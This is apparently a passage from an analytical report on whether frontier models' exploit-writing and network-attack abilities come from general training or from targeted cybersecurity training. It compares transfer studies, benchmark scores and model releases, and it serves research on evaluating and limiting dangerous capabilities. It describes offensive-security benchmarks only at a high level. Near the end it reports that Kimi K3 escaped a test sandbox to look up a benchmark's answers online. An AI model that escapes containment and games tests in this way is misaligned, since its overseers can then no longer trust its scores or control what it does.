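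Some of the gains in the table, including the roughly sixfold rise in the planning score under both methods, probably overstate transfer, because a model fresh from pretraining can fail a test simply by not answering in the expected form. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a base model scored 13% on a standard mathematics test, largely because it ignored the answer template. Imitation training on a different mathematical task taught it the template and raised its score to 55%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 65%, and only those last ten points are good evidence of transfer.

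The planning result also distorts Huan and colleagues' summary figure, a "transferability index" that divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. Because the planning score started so low, its rise accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the reinforcement-learning copy's relative gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. The score on the medical test, the closest in the study to biology, rose by only 2.6 points. Such a small gain would make sense if the medical questions depend mainly on knowledge, but one test isn't enough to establish that.

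### Subjects that need their own training

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and "simulation", which mostly means working out what a program will output without running it. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time, then tested each model on all six.

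Models improved at mathematics, programming and science whichever subject they had trained on, but improved very little at logic, simulation or tables unless they had trained on that particular subject. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three subjects. Further training on almost any subject could then bring out the abilities in mathematics, code and science. This is a hypothesis, because they did not control the pretraining data.

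The contrast was sharpest on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six subjects scored 39.4%. Three models that other groups had trained from the same starting point, on mathematics or on science and engineering more broadly, scored 1.0% or less. Larger models showed a similar gap, with 45.2% against about 1%. However, the test gives partial credit, so even random guesses should earn something. Scores this low suggest that many answers were in the wrong format or incomplete, so the true difference in logical ability may be smaller.

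The division between the two groups of subjects isn't sharp either. On one simulation test, a model trained only for mathematical reasoning scored 69.4%, while the model trained on all six subjects scored 61.7%. Within mathematics and programming, training on other subjects helped much more with easy tests than with hard ones such as competition problems. Dangerous tasks tend to be hard, so that last result may somewhat reassure developers. But Cheng and colleagues also found that a model trained on a mixture of all six subjects did about as well on each subject as a model trained on that subject alone, and frontier models are trained on very broad mixtures.

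Reasoning skill also seems to transfer better between some subjects in one direction than in the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum accuracies for models trained on one subject and tested on another. Training on mathematics was the most useful and raised the guarantee for every other subject. Training on the others did little for mathematics and sometimes lowered its guarantee. SQL, a database query language, was the most isolated subject, and training on other subjects never raised its guarantee above 13%. Since SQL was isolated despite being a form of programming, a dangerous speciality within a familiar field could be isolated too.

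### Transfer to security and biology

Few transfer experiments have measured hacking directly. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) came close to frontier conditions in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open-weight model, on 1,700 programming tasks. Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer, says coding skill carries over to hacking. After the training, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which mixes security tasks with system administration, scientific computing and other work, rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. The overall score does not show how much of the gain came from the security tasks. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks of this kind.

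Their account of what changed is more informative than the scores. Before the extra training, the model's failures on one benchmark were mostly near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the checks for the requested behaviour. Afterwards, it followed specifications more completely and tested its work more thoroughly. In one case, it had to write a decompression program but had no compressed files to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor to make some. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and had learned "a way of finishing work". A model with that habit should be more reliable at every step of a long task, such as building an exploit.

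*unix-ctf* (2026) reports a more direct test. Researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on automatically generated exercises in using the Unix operating system, then gave it 100 challenges from an outside hacking contest. In forensics, which involves recovering information from files, the model went from solving 1 of 15 challenges to solving 6. The total changed less than the mix of challenges it could solve, and the gains were mostly in areas close to ordinary Unix skills. A second version, which had imitated worked examples before the reinforcement learning, did better than the first on new Unix exercises (43.6% versus 27.6%) but worse on the contest (23% versus 32%), where it showed no overall improvement.

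Imitation may also explain a surprising result in *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). On three collections of security challenges, a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned software engineering by imitation solved an average of 12.7%, while a general-purpose model of the same size from a related family solved 23.2%. This is not a clean before-and-after comparison, because the study did not include the coding-specialised model that the software model was built from. But training both models on the same 9,464 simulated records of solved security challenges raised their scores to 26.3% and 27.9% respectively, so the software model had evidently kept enough skill to catch up quickly.

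The same experiment shows that targeted training can matter a good deal. A newer general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 22.0% to 33.4% when trained on the security examples. Models of that generation would have scored about a third lower without them.

Skills can also transfer from security to ordinary programming. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that training a model to write secure code improved its performance on a general software-repair benchmark. If this result holds more widely, a developer who leaves all security work out of training may also lose a little general coding ability.

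Most available experiments in biology measure how skill transfers within the subject or from it to other subjects. *PertMind* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning to predict how cells respond to an intervention. The model could then also infer the intervention from the change in the cells, a task it had not practised. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on medical calculations improved scores on general mathematics and science tests. Neither experiment shows that a model could become good at biology by practising mathematics or code.

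Reasoning skill would probably transfer less well to biology. *BioAlchemy* (2026) notes that current training collections contain much less biological reasoning than mathematical or programming reasoning. If Cheng and colleagues are right, such a subject would benefit less from training in other subjects. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that biology exposes failures that usual reasoning tests often miss, because a new species or disease often involves a different mechanism. In algebra, by contrast, the rules stay the same from one problem to the next.

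### Which documents a model relies on

A developer who filters data needs to know which documents an ability came from, but transfer experiments only measure how training changes test scores. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two models from the company Cohere with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by how much each had influenced the answers.

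The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes, which would be absurdly expensive to do 5 million times. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated the influence of document $x$ with the formula

$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{T} H^{-1} \nabla L(x,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L$ is its prediction error on the document, and $f$ is the log-probability of the answer. The gradient $\nabla L$ describes how training on the document pushes the parameters, and $\nabla f$ describes which parameter changes would make the answer more likely. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the training error curves in each direction, which determines how far a given push moves the parameters. A document scores highly if training on it makes the answer more likely.

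Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though many of the intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for these questions showed how to do similar calculations. For questions about the slope of a line, they included formulas and code that calculated slopes from other numbers. Code was heavily over-represented. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared ten times as often near the top of the rankings as chance would predict.

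This affects what developers can remove by filtering training data by topic. Deleting every document about a particular library would probably prevent a model from learning when it opened, because the model relied on documents that stated the date. Deleting every document that contains the answer to a calculation would have almost no effect on the model's ability to do the calculation. To remove that skill, the developer would have to delete the demonstrations of the method, which in this case are scattered through ordinary mathematics and programming text. If models learn to find software flaws in the same way, the documents that teach the skill may not mention security.

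Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, but usually not with different kinds of mathematics. Procedures may therefore be fairly specific, and a developer could perhaps still filter out one that appears mainly in specialised texts. The study covers only very simple mathematics. It also examined only a sample of the pretraining data, so Ruis and colleagues cannot rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside it, though they consider this unlikely.

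### The unnamed city

A model may be able to infer even a fact whose every explicit statement has been deleted from its training data, if enough indirect evidence remains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests this using Paris, labelled "City 50337". The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the city's distance and direction from other cities, such as that it lies 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. None of the statements identified the city or its country.

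One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another city, narrows it to at most two points, where the circles cross, and a third usually identifies the right one. The researchers made this harder by adding errors to the distances and using only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 training examples for each city.

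They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances again or letting it write out its reasoning. Averaged over the five cities and ten training runs, the model named the right city 56% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about the local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, so the trained model must have combined the evidence during training.

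Other tasks had mixed results. After seeing only inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could often write a simple function, such as adding 14, but it struggled with functions that both multiplied and added. When two unnamed functions produced the data, it identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks tried with both models, and its average error in estimating distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5. The researchers still describe the ability as unreliable and think 2024 models are unlikely to show it in safety-relevant settings, where the hidden facts would be much more complex.

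The analogy with a censored fact is also limited, because GPT-3.5 had learned a great deal about Paris in pretraining, including its location, and only had to match a new label to the city. If a developer had removed everything about a pathogen, the model would have no familiar description to match. The functions task is a little closer to that situation, since the model could define functions with constants that were probably rare in its training data, such as the 883 in x + 883, but that data had covered addition thoroughly.

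Later researchers have mostly studied related abilities instead of repeating the city test on stronger models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts from training to interpret examples they see later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to write insecure code and could then report that its code was insecure, and another that learned nineteenth-century bird names and began to act as if it lived in that century. Models learn more than their training examples state, though these cases concern a model's own behaviour, not hidden technical facts.

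Modern models can also write out long chains of reasoning, which the city test did not allow. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) used unlearning to make models forget well-known algorithms, then gave them problems that required those algorithms. Without hints, at least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms in the easier categories. Success rates stayed well below the original models', but more detailed hints narrowed the gap. Unlearning can leave traces, so the models may have remembered some of these algorithms rather than reinvented them.

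### Transfer or elicitation

Training a model on one subject can raise its score in another for either of two reasons. The model may have built a general skill that it applies to both. Or it may have learned how to do the second task in pretraining but seldom used that ability until the extra training made it do so more often. Researchers call the second case elicitation.

Which explanation is right affects how a developer could remove hacking ability. If post-training only elicits an ability the model gained in pretraining, leaving out security tasks does little good, because training on other subjects can elicit it too. Filtering the pretraining data might still work. But if the model builds the ability from general skill, it may become good at hacking even after careful filtering.

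One way to distinguish the two is to give the original model many attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the original model catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts, the training has mostly made existing solutions more frequent. Cheng and colleagues ran this test on competition mathematics. Their original 7-billion-parameter model caught up at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter one did not catch up in the range they tested. On zebra puzzles, training extended what models of both sizes could solve. The method is only a rough guide, because the results also changed with the settings that control how varied a model's answers are.

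Other evidence favours the view that gains in familiar subjects come from eliciting abilities the model already has. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, and they improved at mathematics and programming nearly as much as models trained on mathematics. The chat requests are unlikely to have taught them much algebra. *PertMind* likewise attributes its results in biology to strategies that the model could already reach. However, *REASONING GYM* (2025) suggests that training on some tasks in a domain can create new abilities that carry over to other tasks in the same domain.

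The best evidence that reinforcement learning creates new skills comes from training within a subject, as with the zebra puzzles. The clearest gains from training on a different subject are in mathematics, programming and science, where pretraining had probably already supplied most of the ability. Pretraining probably supplies most hacking ability too, because the public internet is full of code and discussions of its flaws. If so, programming practice could bring out hacking ability that a model already had.

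None of these transfer experiments removed the target subject from pretraining before training on something else, so they cannot show whether reasoning skill carries over to a subject absent from pretraining. The synthetic experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, which did control pretraining, suggest that transfer requires at least a little exposure to the target subject. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that developers use mid-training to supply the elementary skills that reinforcement learning later combines. A developer who wants to prevent an ability would therefore also have to watch what goes into mid-training.

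## Claude models released without targeted cybersecurity training

Most of the transfer experiments used small models or brief extra training. Commercial releases show how frontier models change over a full development cycle, though without a control group. Anthropic's releases from April to September 2026 are especially useful because the company ran largely the same hacking tests on each new model and said it had not trained several of them for hacking.

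### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5

Until early 2026, Anthropic's models were much better at finding security flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 had found many flaws in Firefox, but when researchers asked it to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and it succeeded 181 times. In a separate search through about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6 reached the third level of the five-level severity scale once and never got higher. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning.

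Carlini and colleagues attribute the change to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of these abilities, and offered it to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws in that software first.

A week later Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to the public. During its training, the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which means trying to make the model worse at hacking without weakening everything else equally. The company disclosed little about how it did this. Outsiders also can't tell how well it worked, because they would need scores from a version of Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts.

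Opus 4.8 followed in May, and Anthropic avoided training it on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic found that, with safeguards off, it did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most hacking tests. It was also better at nearly everything else. Anthropic followed the same policy for Sonnet 5, a model from a smaller and cheaper product line released in June, and for Opus 5, released in July. In the system cards for these two models (the test reports published with each release), Anthropic writes that any hacking skill "likely comes from general improvements in capability". Anthropic is right to say "likely", because neither card's cybersecurity chapter describes an experiment that could establish the cause.

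Anthropic compares Opus 5 mainly with Mythos 5, which is much better at hacking and was released to selected partners in June. Anthropic does not state in the cybersecurity chapter of Mythos 5's model card whether it trained the model on cybersecurity tasks, so a difference between the two models could come from such training or from something else.

Models trained under the same policy can differ greatly in hacking ability. Sonnet 5 produced no working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, while Opus 5 produced 131. Avoiding cybersecurity tasks in training evidently does not keep hacking ability at any particular level.

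### Four tests of hacking ability

OSS-Fuzz, the broadest of the tests, is named after a Google project that continuously feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to see whether they crash. Anthropic's version has about 830 starting points in 228 projects. The model receives a fully patched program and a starting point, with no hint about where a flaw might be. Passing grades range from causing a crash that involves the program's memory, which measures the ability to find flaws, to taking control of what the program does next, which measures the ability to exploit them.

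In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts with crashes that Opus 4.6 found, sorted into 50 categories, and gets five attempts at each category. To succeed, it must write a program that reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which the browser should not allow. Partial control earns half marks. The test uses Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other defences that protect a real user, so a success is only part of a real attack.

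ExploitBench, the test with 16 graded steps, uses 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixed it, which shows where the flaw is. Several of the engine's defences stay on. Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts, half of them with prompts to keep going, and counted how often the model achieved arbitrary code execution.

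CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack. The model works in a simulated network with monitoring software and simulated employees, where it has to choose between routes, obey constraints and recover from failures. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so models should not have seen them in training. Anthropic used nine of them and reports the average success rate.

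All the scores below come from runs without safeguards. The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed:

$$\frac{\text{Opus 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}{\text{Mythos 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}$$

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any finding | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
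| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, code-execution exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The first figure in the table differs from the one in the Opus 5 card, which lists 38.5% as the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which Opus 4.8 scored. The Sonnet 5 card lists 38.5% as the share on which Opus 4.8 failed to score, and the Mythos 5 card lists Opus 4.8's success rate as 61.5%. The Opus 5 card therefore seems to report the failure rate as the success rate. Using its figure would change the share of the gap closed only from 97% to 99%, but would make the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 look like 41 percentage points instead of 18.

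### Why Opus 5 came closer at finding flaws than at exploiting them

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. If hacking requires both general and specialised skills, this is roughly what one would expect from a model with plenty of programming practice but no deliberate practice at attacks.

Carlini and colleagues had the model find flaws by guessing and checking, as in ordinary debugging. Checking is easy because a standard tool detects whether the program has misused its memory, so a developer can run the model many times and keep only the successes. All 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 sent to the browser's developers were real. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

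An exploit has to make a program fail in a controlled way and then get past defences designed to prevent this. Each stage depends on the one before. Even Mythos Preview sometimes found flaws that it could not turn into working exploits, including one in the kind of software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines separate.

In the Firefox tests, Opus 5 gained at least partial control almost as often as Mythos 5 but produced a working exploit much less often. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 218 attempts and turned 131 of them (60%) into working exploits. The corresponding figures were 221 of 225 (98%) for Mythos 5 and 22 of 172 (13%) for Opus 4.8.

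General improvement helped Opus 5 exploit flaws as well as find them. It produced about six times as many working exploits for Firefox as its predecessor and fifty times as many on ExploitBench, while its success at finding flaws rose by less than a third. Failure rates, however, roughly halved for both skills. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets where the model found nothing fell from 38.5% to 20.6%, and the share of Firefox attempts without a working exploit fell from 91.2% to 47.6%. By that measure, Opus 5 improved about equally at finding and exploiting flaws, and exploiting lags behind only because it started from a much lower level.

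The finding measure also appears to have a ceiling. Mythos Preview found something on 76.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets, Opus 5 on 79.4% and Mythos 5 on 80.0%. In September, Anthropic reported 78.7% for Mythos 5.1, a still stronger model that raised the number of complete exploits from 13 to 17. Perhaps the remaining targets have no flaws that a model can find within the limits of the test. Opus 5 may then have closed 97% of the gap only because it reached the same ceiling as the other models, and a harder test might separate them.

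The Firefox score has a different weakness. Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash category the model had started from, so the 250 attempts were far from 250 separate problems. A model can go from near zero to a high score by learning to exploit two particular flaws reliably, without becoming good at exploits in general. When Anthropic ran a version of the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. Anthropic gives no such breakdown for Opus 5, so its 52.4% may reflect a broad skill or a fairly narrow one.

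### Exceptions to the pattern

Withheld practice at exploits does not seem to be the main thing holding Opus 5 back. If it were, the model's shortfall should be largest on the purest tests of exploiting. On ExploitBench, which is such a test and has its defences on, Opus 5 closed 75% of the gap. It also came close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, a collection of 869 known flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software, when each attempt was limited to two hours. In both tests, the model is told which flaw to use.

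Opus 5 did less well the more it had to decide for itself. In the Firefox test, it had the crashes but had to judge which were worth developing, and it closed 55% of the gap. On OSS-Fuzz, it started with no known flaw and closed 31% of the gap in complete exploits. So Opus 5 may lack judgement and persistence in long, open-ended searches more than it lacks exploit technique. Four tests are too few to establish this, and the OSS-Fuzz figure rests on 4 exploits against 13. But it would fit what Anthropic found in biology, where Opus 5 also trails Mythos 5 on long autonomous research tasks. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 mentions no decision to avoid biology in training.

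Sonnet 5 is harder to reconcile with steady general improvement. It was better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at coding and professional work, and it found something on 54.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, up from 31.6%. But its success rate fell from Sonnet 4.6's 65.2% to 52.7% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that each describe a known flaw in general terms and require the model to reproduce it. Sonnet 5 also caused fewer crashes of any kind, so the drop was not due to it finding different flaws from the ones described. Anthropic does not explain the drop. It could reflect less security training than Sonnet 4.6 received, a tendency to stop too soon, or some quirk of the test. Whatever the reason, a model can get better at programming and worse at a closely related security task.

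### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute found no such gap between an early version of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The institute builds simulated computer networks and gives the model a foothold inside, a goal, and up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. To reach the goal, the model has to move from machine to machine, exploiting a series of weaknesses.

On a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for an early version of Mythos 5. The difference could easily be chance. On "Doing Life", a similar network with basic security measures such as antivirus software on every machine, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, only Mythos Preview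 had completed the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 did not, but it got further on average than Mythos 5. The institute concluded that the three models are similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they have access.

These networks contain weaknesses common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. Exploiting them requires patience and a good knowledge of system administration, but seldom a new exploit for a hardened browser. A strong general-purpose agent should do well at this even without practice at attacks. The networks are also easier to attack than real ones, because nobody defends them or acts on the suspicious activity that software records.

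OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is similarly uneven: it matches Mythos Preview on a simulated network but not at writing exploits. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company, and it did slightly better than Mythos Preview on separate expert-level tasks. On ExploitBench, Anthropic measured an average of 4.44 steps for GPT-5.5 and 9.90 for Mythos Preview.

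CyScenarioBench also tests multi-stage attacks, though, and Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap there. Mistakes may do more damage in Irregular's scenarios, because the monitoring responds to the attacker and the model has to deal with constraints and employees. The averages may also be noisy, since there are only nine scenarios. On present evidence, Opus 5 is somewhere between clearly behind Mythos 5 and level with it at planning an attack, depending on which simulation one trusts.

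### Was Mythos Preview trained to attack?

This assumes that Anthropic's account of how it trained the models is right. In the blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Millidge proposes a simpler explanation for the original leap, that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview directly on hacking.

It seems plausible that the model was trained specifically in hacking, since hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning and a rise from two exploits to 181 looks more like the result of practice than a side effect of other training. Anthropic denies this, but its denial doesn't rule out some security exercises among the model's programming tasks.

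The size of the leap is weaker evidence for Millidge's view than it seems. A modest improvement can produce a sudden jump on a test where two flaws account for nearly every success, or on any test that gives credit only for a complete chain of steps. On CyberGym, which has many separate problems, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, a large gain but far smaller than ninetyfold.

Mythos Preview's general abilities also rose unusually fast. Anthropic measured this by adapting an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines a model's results on many tests into one number. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the company's models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date chosen as the end of the earlier period. The estimate for Mythos Preview itself is rough because few tests were hard enough to challenge it. Still, its hacking ability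 could have come from this general improvement.

Anthropic attributes that general leap to particular advances by its human researchers but keeps the details secret, which makes it harder to determine where the hacking ability came from. A better way to train models on any long task would support the company's account. If the advance instead came from adding many new kinds of exercise, some of them in security, that would be closer to Millidge's account. Outside reviewers received more detail, but their task was to judge whether AI had sped up the research, not to find the source of the hacking ability.

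Independent testers cannot tell from scores alone whether a model's attack skills come from general progress or from targeted training. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute sees these skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. A second company's model has reached a similar level, which fits that view but would also fit both companies having trained on similar security exercises. METR, which evaluates frontier models, had the same difficulty with a test of AI research. After Claude models did well on the test, METR wrote that training might plausibly have targeted similar tasks, but it could not tell.

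Opus 5 provides a better argument against the need for direct training, because Anthropic's statement about that model is firmer. Less than four months after Mythos Preview, Opus 5 had roughly caught up with it on several measures:

| Measure | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any finding | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 12 | 4 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 70.8% | 52.4% |
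| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 | 9.90 | 10.14 |

Even if Millidge is right about Mythos Preview, a developer can apparently get most of the way to its level without targeted cybersecurity training, except on the open-ended task of finding a flaw and developing it into a complete exploit. But this argument holds only if Opus 5 did not pick up its skill indirectly from security material.

### Other sources of Opus 5's ability

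Pretraining is the most obvious indirect source, since Anthropic doesn't mention removing security writing in its account of the data. Opus 5's data runs to May 2026. By then, Carlini and colleagues had published a long technical account of how Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws, and the Firefox flaws in the test had been public since Mozilla fixed them. ExploitBench also uses known flaws. Some of Opus 5's success on these tests could come from training on text about these flaws or similar ones.

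Recall of specific flaws is unlikely to be the main explanation for the gains, though general security knowledge from pretraining probably contributes to all these scores. If recall explained most of the gains, they should be smaller on private tests. Opus 5 did improve less on CyScenarioBench, whose scenarios are private, than on the Firefox test. But the AI Security Institute's networks are also private, and the institute judged Opus 5's performance on them similar to that of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

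Text written by other models is a second possible route. Anthropic lists such synthetic data among the sources for Opus 5 but does not say which models wrote it or what subjects it covers. Suppose Mythos Preview wrote some of the programming solutions in that data. A model that is very good at spotting memory errors might show how to look for them in ordinary coding work, and Opus 5 could learn the habit without seeing a task labelled as cybersecurity. If Mythos Preview had itself been trained on attacks, Opus 5 would then have indirectly received some of that targeted training. There is no evidence that this happened, but nothing Anthropic has published rules it out.

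Part of the improvement may also come from greater persistence. On a test of speeding up AI training code, Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up work and judged the result good enough, although its best attempts were much better. Anthropic took this to mean that the model had the capability but did not use it consistently. Anthropic says Opus 5 is much better at checking its work and continuing until it succeeds. A model that gives up early will rarely finish an exploit, so Opus 4.8's low scores may understate what it could do. But persistence can't explain the whole difference, because Opus 4.8 produced only two complete exploits on ExploitBench even though half of its attempts included prompts to continue.

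Model size complicates the comparison with Mythos 5. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, so Opus 5 may be smaller. A smaller model could match a larger one on everyday programming and still fall short on the hardest exploits, even if both had the same training.

### Did withholding practice make a difference?

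One comparison hints that leaving out targeted cybersecurity training made Opus 5 weaker at hacking. Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos 5 at much of the work that hacking is supposed to depend on. It led every other model on Frontier-Bench, a demanding test of agentic coding. Of the six AI research tasks in its system card, it beat Mythos 5 on three and was slightly behind on a fourth. One of the three was speeding up code that is already well optimised, where Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold improvement and Mythos 5 an 8-fold one. If hacking ability simply followed coding ability, Opus 5 should have produced about as many exploits as Mythos 5, but it produced far fewer. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi attributes the model's weakness at cyber offence partly to the decision to avoid relevant training.

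That may well be right, but the comparison cannot establish it. The two models may differ in size and in many details of training, and the biology results show that Opus 5 can match Mythos 5 on short tests and still be weaker at long, difficult work. It is also not known whether Mythos 5 had the practice that Opus 5 lacked.

The estimated shortfall also depends on which model is compared with Opus 5. In September, Mythos 5.1 produced working Firefox exploits in 98.0% of attempts and 222 code-execution exploits on ExploitBench. Measured against that model, Opus 5 closed 49% of the gap on Firefox and 44% on ExploitBench, compared with 55% and 75% in the July figures. The shortfall at writing exploits is therefore larger than the July figures suggest, or at least the stronger models have extended their lead since then.

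The absolute scores matter more to a developer deciding on a policy. Opus 5 would probably have been better at attacks, perhaps by a wide margin, if it had also trained on them. Even without that training, it can take over a small company's network in a simulation and write an exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in half of its attempts. Leaving out the training may have slowed the growth of these abilities, but they still grew from one release to the next. Measuring any slowdown would require training the same model with and without the security material, which is close to what Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

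## Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security training data

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. K3 was much better at general work than at writing exploits, so on its own it offers some evidence that a model can be good at the first without being as good at the second.

### A strong general model with no complete exploits

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's download page, lists its purposes as long coding projects, knowledge work and reasoning. K3 was the first open model to top WebDev Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare websites built by different models. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports K3's rating as 1,678 Elo points, against 1,634 for Claude Fable 5. That gap means people would prefer K3's site in about 56% of direct comparisons between the two. Neurohive also reports that K3 designed and verified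 a small prototype chip in 48 hours without human help.

A week after K3's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits, so refusals don't explain the result.

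The contrast is smaller when partial progress counts. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. In Anthropic's own runs of the benchmark, Opus 4.8 completed about 35% of the steps and almost never produced a finished exploit. The set-ups differed, so the two scores may not be comparable, but if they are, K3 performed about as well as Anthropic's public model had two months earlier.

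K3 was also less weak at other kinds of hacking. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and was more impressed. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks, including some in browser exploitation and memory corruption, and says K3 was good at adapting publicly known techniques. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

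K3's weakness was fairly specific. It could attack poorly defended systems with known methods but could not finish an exploit for a well-defended browser engine. This shows that a model can be near the top at general work and well behind at one dangerous skill. But building attractive websites requires very little knowledge of how programs manage memory, so WebDev Arena may overstate how good K3 was at the programming that matters for exploits.

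### The distillation explanation

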